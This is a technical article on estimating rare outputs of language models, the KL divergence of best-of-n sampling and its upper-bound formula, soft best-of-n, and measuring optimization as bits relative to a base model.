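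The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the data. The tail forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They warn that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the small set, because the fit uses only ten values. An effective n extrapolated this way is probably best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

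### Making rare answers common

Another approach is *importance sampling*, which draws answers from an altered distribution that favors rare ones, then corrects for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling with 1,000 samples mostly matched direct estimates that used 10,000.

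*Splitting* breaks a rare event into more common steps. To estimate a one-in-a-million probability, we could keep the top tenth of the samples, generate variations that stay above that level, and repeat for a total of six one-in-ten steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to study how severe a model's responses can get.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem *low-probability estimation*. They tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction, using three small language models. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was allowed about 65,000 model calls, and they checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random samples.

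Importance sampling did best, ahead of a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations. A simple bell-curve fit was barely better than always giving the same estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the activation method tended to overestimate. Their splitting method had less bias, but the activation method scored better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty. If we used these methods to estimate the share of base answers that beat a policy answer, an estimate of zero would make n infinite, and an overestimate would make n too small.

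Dorman and colleagues study the setting closest to ranking answers to one prompt. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often a model's completions get extreme scores. Their method repeatedly cuts a completion at some point, regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favors extreme scores. They demonstrate it on a model of children's stories with only 8 million parameters, so the compute it needs on a large model could be a serious obstacle.

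### Extrapolating success rates and best-of-n curves

More prompts can't make up for too few samples per prompt. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that m samples per prompt generally don't determine pass@k for any k above m, even with unlimited prompts. If p is a prompt's success rate, the data determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^m, but pass@k also depends on the averages of higher powers.

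They illustrate this with four public sets of results that have 10,000 attempts per problem. With only 16 attempts per problem, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts would be uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range would narrow to about 3% on two sets of math problems and to almost nothing on a third set.

A forecast beyond m therefore relies on an assumed distribution of success rates, often a Beta. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that an earlier method of fitting this distribution, which sorts problems into bins, is consistently biased downward. Singh and Singh tested a different Beta-based forecast and found that, under one convention for handling very low success rates, it understated the remaining failures on one dataset by a factor of at least 85.

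Extrapolation has also succeeded. Gao and colleagues used data up to n = 1,000 to choose a formula for how the larger reward model's score changes with n under best-of-n, and report that it predicted the score well at n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the scores of the reward model used to select the samples, and their extrapolations of those scores to stronger optimization were systematically too low.

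## The formula log n − (n−1)/n and why it is only an upper bound

We compute the KL-equivalent n from a policy's KL divergence, not its rank. To do this, we need the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, for which the standard formula is log n − (n−1)/n nats. The formula depends only on n, so evaluating it requires no samples or output probabilities. But it is exact only when every individual output has negligible probability under the base model. Otherwise the true divergence is lower, sometimes much lower.

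### Deriving the formula

Without ties, best-of-n multiplies the base model's probability for an answer of rank u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over best-of-n's own answers, whose ranks we write as U:

KL = average of log(n·U^(n−1))

= log n + (n − 1) × (average of log U)

= log n − (n − 1)/n.

The last line uses a fact from the maximum-likelihood estimate of n, that −log U averages exactly 1/n under best-of-n.

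| n | log n | KL from the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.0 |

A procedure that sampled evenly from exactly the top 1/n of the distribution would have a divergence of log n. The OpenAI post notes that one might naively guess the same for best-of-n, because it does roughly the same thing. But best-of-n is less strict: the best of 64 answers falls outside the top 1/64 about 37% of the time. This looseness lowers the divergence by nearly one nat when n is large.

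Each further nat multiplies n by about 2.7. To find n from a divergence of D nats, we solve log n + 1/n = D + 1. For D above 1 or so, the solution is close to e^(D+1) − 1, which gives the figure of 60,000 tries for 10 nats.

### How a condition went missing

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give the formula in a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a paper on training language models to write summaries that people prefer. They present it as exact and state no conditions. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n for n up to 2,048. At the same average reward, human labelers found the two about equally good, but the policy trained by reinforcement learning was farther from the starting model in KL divergence. Because the formula can only overstate the divergence of best-of-n, the true difference was at least as large as the one they found.

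Hilton and Gao wrote in their 2022 post that the formula is exact as long as the distribution has no "point masses", meaning single outputs with a probability above zero. No language model strictly meets this condition, because its answers are finite strings of tokens and each possible string has some probability. The formula can still be an excellent approximation if all those probabilities are tiny.

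Later papers often used the formula without the condition. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports 3.17 nats for best-of-64, which is the formula's upper bound. The same table gives 0.55 nats for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, but that figure was estimated by sampling from the model. The bound is probably close to the true value for summaries, which can vary in many ways, but it would not be for one-word answers.

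Beirami and colleagues list six papers that treat the formula as an equality, including the OpenAI post. They describe the condition as implicit in the post's derivation, which is a little unfair given the remark about point masses. Their contribution was to show how inaccurate the formula can be without the condition, and to prove that any error is an overestimate.

### A coin flip with unlimited tries

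The exact divergence requires the exact probabilities of best-of-n, which we found earlier by placing the base model's answers on a line from worst to best. If an answer's right edge is at F and its left edge at F⁻, best-of-n returns it with probability

F^n − (F⁻)^n.

Beirami and colleagues put these probabilities into the definition of KL divergence for a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n tries produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. The table compares the exact results with the formula, then shows the n we would get by converting the exact KL divergence or win rate back.

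| Actual n | True KL (nats) | KL from the formula | n recovered from true KL | n recovered from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because a policy that always gave the better output would only double that output's probability. The formula, however, grows with n without limit. The win rate never exceeds 0.75, so the rank formula gives an effective n of at most 3, the ceiling we found earlier for two equally likely answers. Solving the KL formula for n using the true divergence gives at most 4.3. Best-of-10 and best-of-a-million are nearly the same policy here, and telling them apart by any statistic of their outputs would take an enormous number of samples.

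A coin is an extreme case, but pass-or-fail scoring also makes the formula overestimate the divergence. The earlier base model passes a programming test 30% of the time. If best-of-n picks at random among the programs that pass, its divergence can't exceed −log 0.3, or 1.20 nats. The formula already reaches that limit at n = 8, where the true divergence is 0.93 nats.

### Why the error goes only one way

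Beirami and colleagues prove that the true divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n for every prompt and every n, so the bound also holds on average over any set of prompts. Their proof uses the same line of answers. Best-of-n picks n random points on the line and returns the answer under the rightmost one.

The formula gives the divergence for the exact position of the winning point. But the output is only an answer, which doesn't show where the point fell within that answer's stretch of the line. The formula therefore counts differences in position that are lost in the output.

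If an answer's stretch runs from a to b, its probability is b^n − a^n under best-of-n and b − a under the base model. The ratio of the first to the second is the average of n·u^(n−1) over the stretch. The exact KL divergence applies x log x to this average, while the formula applies x log x at every point and then averages. Because x log x is convex (its graph curves upward), the first result can't be larger than the second. Adding up the stretches proves the theorem.

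In the earlier example, the base model gives a one-line definition 80% of the time and a better, longer explanation otherwise. Best-of-two gives the longer explanation with probability 0.36 and has a true divergence of 0.07 nats, but the formula gives 0.19. Nearly all of the difference comes from the one-line definition, because it covers the stretch from 0 to 0.8, where the multiplier 2u changes a great deal. The longer explanation adds less than 0.001 nats to the gap because it covers only the stretch from 0.8 to 1, where the multiplier is almost constant.

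### When the formula is nearly exact

If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most

2n(n − 1)δ.

A sharper version of this bound replaces δ with the probability that two base-model samples are identical. The gap is therefore small when n²δ is far below 1, which roughly means that n samples are unlikely to include a duplicate.

To guarantee an error below 0.01 nats at n = 1,000, the most probable answer must have a probability below about one in 200 million. For n = 60,000, the limit is about one in 720 billion. Long answers often meet these limits easily. A 50-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a total probability of about 10^−15.

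The bound is also very loose. With 1,000 equally likely answers and n = 100, it allows an error of 19.8 nats, more than five times the formula's value of 3.6. The actual error is about 0.0004 nats. So a large n²δ makes this guarantee useless, but the formula may still be accurate.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, study a model whose outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If larger numbers score higher, best-of-n has density n·y^(n−1), where y is the output, and the formula holds exactly. For one particular reward function, best-of-n is also the tilted policy, which earns the highest average reward for its KL divergence. They then replace the continuous range with d equally likely values and keep the same reward. The divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy is then about 1/(8d²) nats for large n, provided d is larger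 still. With a hundred possible outputs, that is about 0.00001 nats. Large errors in the formula usually come from one answer having a lot of probability, especially at the top of the ranking, rather than from discreteness itself.

### When it fails without limit

Let ε be the base model's probability for its highest-scoring answer. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a policy that always gives that answer, and the divergence of best-of-n from the base model rises toward −log ε but never exceeds it. The formula keeps growing with n, so once n is far above 1/ε, the gap between the formula and the true divergence grows like log(nε).

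If the top answer has a probability of 0.1, the true divergence can't exceed 2.3 nats. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9, which is 3.6 nats too high. Using the formula to convert the true divergence back to n would give about 26 instead of 1,000, and the rank formula would give about 19. In general, if the top answer has probability ε, the KL-equivalent n of best-of-n levels off near 2.7/ε − 1, somewhat above the rank formula's ceiling of 2/ε − 1.

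Beirami and colleagues suggest a rough test using n times the base-model probability of the answer that best-of-n returns. The formula should be close if this product is far below 1 and may be badly off if it is far above 1. The product is also the average number of times that answer would appear in n fresh draws, so a pool with many exact copies of the winning answer is a warning sign even when the model's probabilities are unavailable.

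### Estimating the divergence from the winner's probability

The exact calculation requires the probability and position of every possible answer, which is out of reach for a language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses only the winner. We run best-of-n once, look up the winner's probability ε under the base model, and calculate q = (1 − ε)^n, the chance that n draws would all miss that answer. The estimate is

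(1 − q)·log((1 − q)/ε) + q·(log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n).

This expression treats the winner as the best answer the base model could give. The first term is the exact contribution of an answer with the winner's width at the top of the line, and the second applies the continuous formula to everything below it.

For n = 20, the formula gives 2.05 nats. The estimate is 0.69 nats if the winner has a probability of 0.5, and 2.05 nats, practically the same as the formula, if the probability is 0.01. The estimate can never be negative or exceed the formula's value.

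The estimate is a proven upper bound on the divergence if it uses the probability of the true top answer. But we usually don't know which answer that is, and the winner of a single run may be a different one. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate is still an upper bound on average when it uses the winner's probability. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. They do prove that a simpler estimate, log((1 − q)/ε), is an upper bound when averaged over winners. When repeated answers are rare, this simpler estimate is close to log n, which is nearly one nat too high.

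Tests of the estimate used models with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely outputs. For each model, the true divergence followed the formula at first, then leveled off when n was around the number of outputs. The estimate stayed close to the true divergence throughout. These tests are easy in one respect, because every possible winner has the same probability, so the estimate has no random variation.

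In two harder examples, which the paper describes as cherry-picked, the best output was rare. In one, the best of five outputs had a probability of 0.0001 and the other four were equally likely. The divergence levels off near 1.4 nats because best-of-n soon returns the second-best output almost every time. It rises again only when n reaches about 10,000 and the best output starts to appear. On average, the estimate reproduced this plateau and second rise, which the formula misses. Single runs varied a lot, depending on whether they included the rare output. Anyone using the estimate in such a case would have to average it over many runs of n samples each.

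They also tried four prompts on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. Two had fairly predictable answers: "What is the capital of France?" and a request to turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes/no question. The others asked for a description of a computer motherboard and for three tips for staying healthy. Each answer's score was its log probability under the model, so best-of-n favored the most common answers. In a second round, best-of-n favored the shortest answers.

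On the two predictable prompts, the formula was already loose at n of about 20. The estimate was much lower than the formula's value and very close to the sharper upper bound, which used the top answer's probability as estimated from 100 samples. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement with the true divergence would be. Scoring answers by their probability is also close to a worst case for the formula. A reward model that preferred unusual answers would make the top answer rarer and the formula more accurate.

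### Converting a KL divergence into n

If a policy has a KL divergence of D nats, its KL-equivalent n is the n at which the formula equals D. Because the formula is an upper bound, best-of-n at that n has a true divergence of D or less. The KL-equivalent n is therefore a lower bound on the number of tries needed to match the policy's divergence, and there may be no number that does.

The policy in the two-answer example has a divergence of 0.38 nats, which the formula converts to n = 2.8. As we saw earlier, best-of-n matches that policy at n = 4.1, so the formula understates the true n by about a third. A policy that always gives the longer explanation has a divergence of 1.61 nats, which the formula converts to n = 12.6. But best-of-n cannot reach that divergence at any finite n, because there is always some chance that every draw is a one-line definition.

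For the same reason, the figure of 60,000 in the OpenAI post is best read as a minimum, and possibly no n is large enough. Best-of-n can reach 10 nats on a prompt only if the top-scoring answer has a base-model probability below about one in 22,000. The top-scoring summary of a text is probably that unlikely, but an obvious one-word answer to a question is not.

Averaging over prompts can hide the problem. Suppose half the prompts in a test set work like the fair coin and the other half are open-ended. Best-of-64 has a true divergence of 0.69 nats on the first half and 3.17 on the second, for an average of 1.93. The formula converts this average to an n of about 18, even though we took the best of 64 on every prompt. Because the average alone doesn't show this error, it helps to look at the divergences prompt by prompt before converting them.

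The error also affects published comparisons, which often plot win rate or reward against KL divergence to see which method gains the most for a given distance from the base model. Plots that use the formula place best-of-n too far from the base model, so, as Beirami and colleagues point out, its real trade-off is at least as good as they suggest. In the coin example, best-of-n gets a win rate of 0.75 at a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, but the formula's estimate of the divergence grows without limit as n increases, while the win rate stays the same.

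They also conjecture that, even with ties, best-of-n with a true divergence of D never has a higher win rate than the continuous formulas allow at D. If so, converting best-of-n's true divergence into n always gives at least as large a number as converting its win rate. The coin table fits this, with 4.3 from the divergence and 3.0 from the win rate. The conjecture covers only best-of-n, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning can have a KL-equivalent n that differs from its rank-equivalent n for other reasons.

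### Continuous outputs and other divergences

Beirami and colleagues assumed a finite number of possible answers, each with a different score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same bound without either assumption. The bound therefore also applies to image models, whose outputs may be continuous, and to scorers that give many answers the same score.

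His proof starts from exponential random variables, because any distribution of scores can be produced by drawing one and applying a function that never decreases. That function preserves order, so the best-of-n score is the same function applied to the largest of n exponential variables. The divergence between the largest of n exponentials and a single one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n.

The remaining steps go from exponentials to scores and from scores to answers. Applying the same procedure to two random variables can't increase the divergence between them (the data processing inequality). The divergence may fall if the procedure merges different values, as when a whole range becomes a single answer. If every step can be reversed, the divergence stays the same and the formula is exact. Mroueh shows that this holds when scores vary continuously, without gaps, and each answer has its own score.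 When several answers share a score, his argument requires best-of-n and the base model to choose among them in the same proportions, which they do if best-of-n breaks ties at random.

The same argument works for a large family of other measures of the difference between two distributions. We can replace the logarithm in the derivation with another function and integrate over the density n·u^(n−1). The values below are Mroueh's bounds at n = 64.

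| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | At n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model | log n − (n−1)/n | 3.17 |
| KL divergence with the two models swapped | n − 1 − log n | 58.8 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 31.3 |
| Total variation distance | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.92 |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of outputs. Here it is 0.92, so best-of-64 overlaps little with ordinary sampling. The swapped KL divergence is far larger than the usual one because best-of-n almost never returns some answers that the base model often gives. An answer of median rank becomes about 10^17 times less likely under best-of-64. This barely affects the usual KL divergence, which averages over the answers that best-of-n does return. So 3.17 nats doesn't mean that best-of-64 stays near the base model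 in every sense.

Mroueh also shows that if the base model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy with a divergence of KL nats can raise the average score by at most σ·√(2·KL). For best-of-n, we can replace KL with the formula, which gives a maximum gain of 2.50 standard deviations at n = 61. The actual gain for normally distributed scores is 2.33 standard deviations, so the bound is fairly tight in this case.

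Some systems apply best-of-n several times within a single answer. They draw n versions of the next block of tokens, keep the best, and continue from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is then at most the average number of blocks times log n − (n−1)/n. With eight blocks and n = 4, this bound is 5.1 nats. For best-of-n over whole answers, the formula gives the same value when n is about 440. Yet the blockwise procedure generates only about as many tokens as four complete answers, so the number of samples drawn can be a poor guide to how far a procedure may move from the base model.

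### Soft best-of-n

Always taking the highest score is risky when the scorer is unreliable. *Soft best-of-n* also draws n samples, but chooses one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score). At β = 0 every sample has an equal chance, so the result is an ordinary sample from the base model. As β grows, soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its divergence when the scores are ranks between 0 and 1:

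KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−β)) ).

A sample is most likely to be selected when it scores 1 and all the others score 0. Its chance is then e^β/(e^β + n − 1), compared with 1/n if we chose uniformly at random. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio inside the logarithm. No answer's probability can rise by more than this factor, so the average log ratio can't exceed the factor's logarithm.

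The bound is exact at β = 0, where it equals zero. As β grows, it approaches log n, which is nearly one nat above the older formula, log n − (n−1)/n, when n is large. Aminian and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is looser for ordinary best-of-n and leave a tighter one to future work.

The experiments used a small language model with a strong and a weak reward model, and converted scores to ranks by sampling 256 responses per prompt. With the weak reward model, another language model judged the chosen answers to be less harmless when n was large, though soft selection reduced this decline.

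The bound can also be very loose between the two extremes. If the scores are ranks u and β is 8, soft best-of-64 has a bound of 4.1 nats. As n increases, the bound approaches 8 nats, but the procedure approaches a fixed policy that multiplies each answer's base-model probability by an amount proportional to e^(8u). That policy is only 1.08 nats from the base model.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that soft best-of-n is never farther from the base model than the policy it approaches as n grows. In the example, this makes 1.08 nats a ceiling for every n. The paper also gives an upper bound that we can estimate from scores alone. For each pool of n samples, we calculate the selection probabilities λ and add up λ·log(nλ), which measures how far the probabilities are from equal. The average of this sum over many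 pools is at least as large as the true divergence and never larger than the bound of Aminian and colleagues. It can exceed the divergence of the limiting policy by at most log 2, and a numerical search suggests that the true maximum excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

They checked this under four reward schemes on a model with eight possible outputs, small enough for an exact calculation. The schemes ranged from high rewards for common outputs to high rewards for rare ones. The bound of Aminian and colleagues was the same in all four cases because it depends only on n, β and the range of the rewards. The true divergence was much larger when rare outputs had high rewards, and the new estimate followed it closely.

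However, the new estimate does not improve on the older formula for ordinary best-of-n. When β is very large, one sample in each pool gets all the selection probability, and the estimate becomes log n. The older formula is still the better bound in that case, and Beirami and colleagues' estimate is the better choice when the winning answer is common.

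## Reading a rank as bits of optimization

We can also restate a rank in bits without knowing any of the policy's probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a general way to do this in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. We count the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one a process achieved and divide by the total number of possible outcomes. This gives the chance that a random pick would do at least as well, and its negative base-2 logarithm is the "optimization power" in bits. A process that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes gets −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. At twenty bits, a random pick would do at least as well about one time in a million.

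Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, but Yudkowsky also allows other weightings. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* weights each outcome by its probability if nobody had optimized. When we rank a policy's answers among base-model samples, the base model supplies those probabilities. Without ties, the share of base samples at least as good as a given answer is 1 − rank, so the answer has

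−log₂(1 − rank)

bits. Each halving of the top fraction adds one bit. Ranks of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 give 1, 2 and 3 bits, while 0.90 gives 3.3 and 0.99 gives 6.6.

When samples tie, we should use the share of base samples that score at least as high as the policy's answer, because Yudkowsky counts equal outcomes in full and a rank counts them as half. In the earlier two-answer example, the base model gives the longer explanation 20% of the time, so that answer counts as 2.3 bits. Using its rank of 0.9 would give 3.3 bits. The rank formula is always one bit too high for the top-scoring answer.

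An answer that beats every sample in a finite pool would get infinitely many bits unless we count the answer itself as a member of the pool. If we do count it, beating all 100 samples in a pool of base samples gives log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits.

### The same formula in biology and statistics

Biologists use this formula to measure how rare a useful structure is. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, call the result "functional information" and credit the idea to Jack Szostak and coworkers. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of possible configurations that perform some function at least as well as a given one. There are 4^n possible RNA sequences of n nucleotides, so a uniquely best sequence has 2n bits and the worst has none.

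Functional information is very hard to calculate for most systems because it requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs. It is easier to estimate for language models because we can sample from the base model.

A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is that the base model produced a certain answer, the p-value is the share of base samples that score at least as high. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting p-values to S-values, defined as −log₂(p). The S-value is the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. An answer at rank 0.95 has a p-value of 0.05, the conventional threshold, which converts to 4.3 bits and is only slightly more surprising than four heads in a row.

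Rafi and Greenland also stress that an S-value measures only information against a hypothesis, never support for it. By the same logic, an answer with few bits isn't evidence that training left the model unchanged.

### Four bit counts for best-of-n

At least four figures could reasonably be called "the bits" of best-of-n, and for n = 16 they range from 2.65 to 4.88.

The simplest way to convert n to bits is log₂(n), which treats best-of-16 as landing in the top sixteenth of the base distribution. That gives 4 bits, and each doubling of n adds one more.

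We could instead start from the average rank, n/(n + 1). The fraction of samples above it is 1/(n + 1), which gives log₂(n + 1) bits, or 4.09 bits for n = 16.

We could also convert each output's rank to bits and then average. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* argues for an average of this kind because bits add up across independent tasks. A machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle gets 3 bits for one puzzle and 6 for two, though it hasn't become more powerful. The commenter would call the figure for a single run "optimization pressure exerted" and keep "optimization power" for the average over the outcomes we expect. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* likewise defines the power of an action as an average over its possible outcomes.

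For best-of-n, this average is H_n/ln 2, where H_n is the nth harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For a base sample, 1 − rank is uniform between 0 and 1, so −ln(1 − rank) is an exponential random variable with an average of 1. This quantity rises with rank, so its value for best-of-n is the largest of n such variables, which averages H_n. Dividing by ln 2 converts the natural logarithm to base 2. Mroueh used the same exponentials to prove the bound on KL divergence.

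The average of the largest is the average time until the last of n light bulbs fails, if their lifetimes are exponential with an average of one year. The first bulb fails after 1/n years on average. Because lifetimes are exponential, a bulb that still works is as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1) years on average, and so on until the last bulb, which takes a full year. The total is H_n. For n = 16 it is 3.38, and dividing by ln 2 gives 4.88 bits.

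The remaining figure is the value of the KL formula from the previous section, divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits. For n = 16, it is 2.65 bits. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence. The table assumes no ties, which makes the formula exact.

| n | log₂(n) | log₂(n + 1) | Average bits per output, H_n/ln 2 | KL formula in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
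| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.32 | 3.01 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.09 | 4.88 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 6 | 6.02 | 6.84 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 9.97 | 10.80 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 15.87 | 16.71 | 14.43 |

Mixing up the columns can produce large errors. Raising 2 to the power of the average bits per output would make best-of-16 look like best-of-29, and using the KL figure as the exponent instead would make it look like best-of-6.

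### Why the counts differ

The first row of the table is for a single random draw from the base model, with no selection. It still averages 1.44 bits per output because this measure can't go below zero. The worst possible answer gets 0 bits, half of all draws get more than 1, and a few get many. By contrast, the base model's KL divergence from itself is zero.

Averaging the ranks before taking the logarithm gives a random draw exactly 1 bit. It also removes most of the extra weight that the logarithm gives to results far out in the tail.

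A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests subtracting from a policy's score the bits it would get if we ranked its outputs among its own samples. Without ties, that is 1.44 bits for any policy. The base model then gets zero, as it should, and best-of-16 gets 3.43 bits. The commenter presents the corrected score as an analogue of KL divergence, but 3.43 bits is still well above best-of-16's actual KL divergence of 2.65 bits.

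Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by at most n, so each answer adds at most log₂(n) bits to the average that makes up the KL divergence. Most add less, and for large n the average is 1.44 bits below log₂(n). The bits per output have no such limit. For example, best-of-16 sometimes picks a one-in-a-thousand answer, which counts as 10 bits. For large n, these lucky results outweigh the poor ones, and the average is 0.83 bits above log₂(n). The gap between the two measures therefore stays at about 2.3 bits as n grows.

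This difference matters for evidence. Another comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares Yudkowsky's measure to a p-value and objects that both use the chance of doing *at least* this well. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

The same thing happens with best-of-16. An answer at rank 0.7 has 1.7 bits, which looks like a little optimization. But best-of-16 is about 13 times less likely than the base model to return an answer there, so the answer is fairly strong evidence against best-of-16. To judge which of two known models produced an answer, we should take the ratio of the probabilities they give it. The average logarithm of this ratio is the KL divergence.

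### Dependence on the baseline and the ordering

If we count all outcomes equally, the number of bits depends on how many outcomes we list. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of compressing the human genome. Searching among all programs under ten gigabytes is probably no harder than searching among those under one gigabyte, but the longer list would add about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines listing countless ways to break the laws of physics, which would make anything that left the laws intact look like an extraordinary optimizer.

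Weighting outcomes by their default probability solves this problem, because outcomes that never happen by default add nothing. It also separates the effect of the training under study from the effect of everything that came before. If the baseline were random strings of tokens, even a mediocre answer would score hundreds of bits, and the base model could already achieve nearly all of them.

The number of bits depends on someone's beliefs about what would have happened without the process, which some readers find odd in a measure of what the process does. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* addresses this with the example of a room-tidying robot. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, a tidy room means 11 bits. Growing more certain that the room would have stayed messy raises the number, so knowing more doesn't make the robot's optimization disappear. Anyone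 who prefers to avoid counterfactuals can run a controlled experiment instead, setting up the same messy room with and without the robot.

For trained models, the base model is the control, and the number of bits applies only to that base model. An answer that beats all but one in a thousand of a weak model's samples has about 10 bits relative to that model, but if it beats only half of a stronger model's samples, it has 1 bit relative to the stronger one.

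The ordering also has to be fixed in advance. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so if we decide afterward that the observed sequence was the goal, the sequence counts as 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky raises this problem and answers that describing something by its goals is worthwhile only if doing so shortens the whole account of its behavior, even after counting the description of the goals.

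If we score one answer with k reward models and report the highest result in bits, we should subtract log₂(k) bits as a precaution. A base-model answer has at most a k/2^b chance of reaching b bits on at least one of the k reward models, so picking the best of eight can add up to 3 bits by luck.

### Ignoring how much better an outcome is

Bits are computed from ranks, so they also don't reflect how close second place out of three was to first. Researchers have proposed several alternatives to fix this, so far without much success.

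*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing the share of probability with a share of value. It measures the value of each outcome relative to the worst one, then takes the fraction of the default average that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The worst outcome adds nothing to that average, so the second best of three outcomes always gets zero bits, however good it is, and the change doesn't help in the case that motivated it.

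The post rejects the idea for a different reason, its sensitivity to the worst outcome. It claims that adding an impossible, terrible outcome could push the score as low as we like. Under the post's own formula, the score would instead approach Yudkowsky's original figure, because all the real outcomes would look about equally good next to the terrible one. Either way, the fact that an impossible outcome changes the score is enough reason to reject the measure.

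The post also examines a proposal by John Wentworth, another forum writer, to turn a utility function into a probability distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to its utility. Maximizing average utility is then the same as minimizing the average number of bits needed to encode outcomes with a code designed for that distribution. But one action's advantage over another in bits equals its advantage in utility, so doubling every utility doubles that advantage in bits. This makes such a count arbitrary for reward-model scores.

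One commenter would report the improvement in standard deviations of the default distribution instead of in bits. Going from 16 tries to 256 doubles log₂(n) from 4 to 8, but if scores follow a bell curve, the average best score rises only from about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean to 2.8.

Another commenter, who studies optimization as movement up an ordering, thinks utilities are needed only for choosing between gambles. Suppose five outcomes run from A, the worst, to E, the best. The ordering alone doesn't determine whether a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E.

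A policy's varied outputs are a gamble of this kind, so any average over them depends on a judgment about how large the differences between ranks are. A policy whose answers all have rank 0.9 has a higher average rank than one that alternates equally between 0.999 and 0.5, whose average is about 0.75. But the alternating policy has a higher average in bits, at 5.5 per output compared with 3.3. Averaging bits assumes that every halving of the top fraction is worth the same.

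### Cheap ways to score many bits

A process can score many bits with almost no effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two outputs qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant-sounding MP3 file. Far more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

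Yudkowsky replies that the first task seems easy only because people see the pattern at once. It would be the harder of the two for someone who tried random outputs and learned only whether each one passed. He thinks how impressive a solution seems to people is a more complicated idea, which should be built on top of optimization power. This is a fair defense of the definition, but it implies that bits don't measure how difficult a task is for any particular solver.

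Other commenters point out that luck and circumstances also count. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account has more optimization power than Einstein. Conversely, an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can score at most about 1 bit, even if it builds vast machinery to make sure. Pass-or-fail scoring limits a trained model in the same way. On the earlier programming test, which the base model passes 30% of the time, no policy can score more than 1.7 bits per answer.

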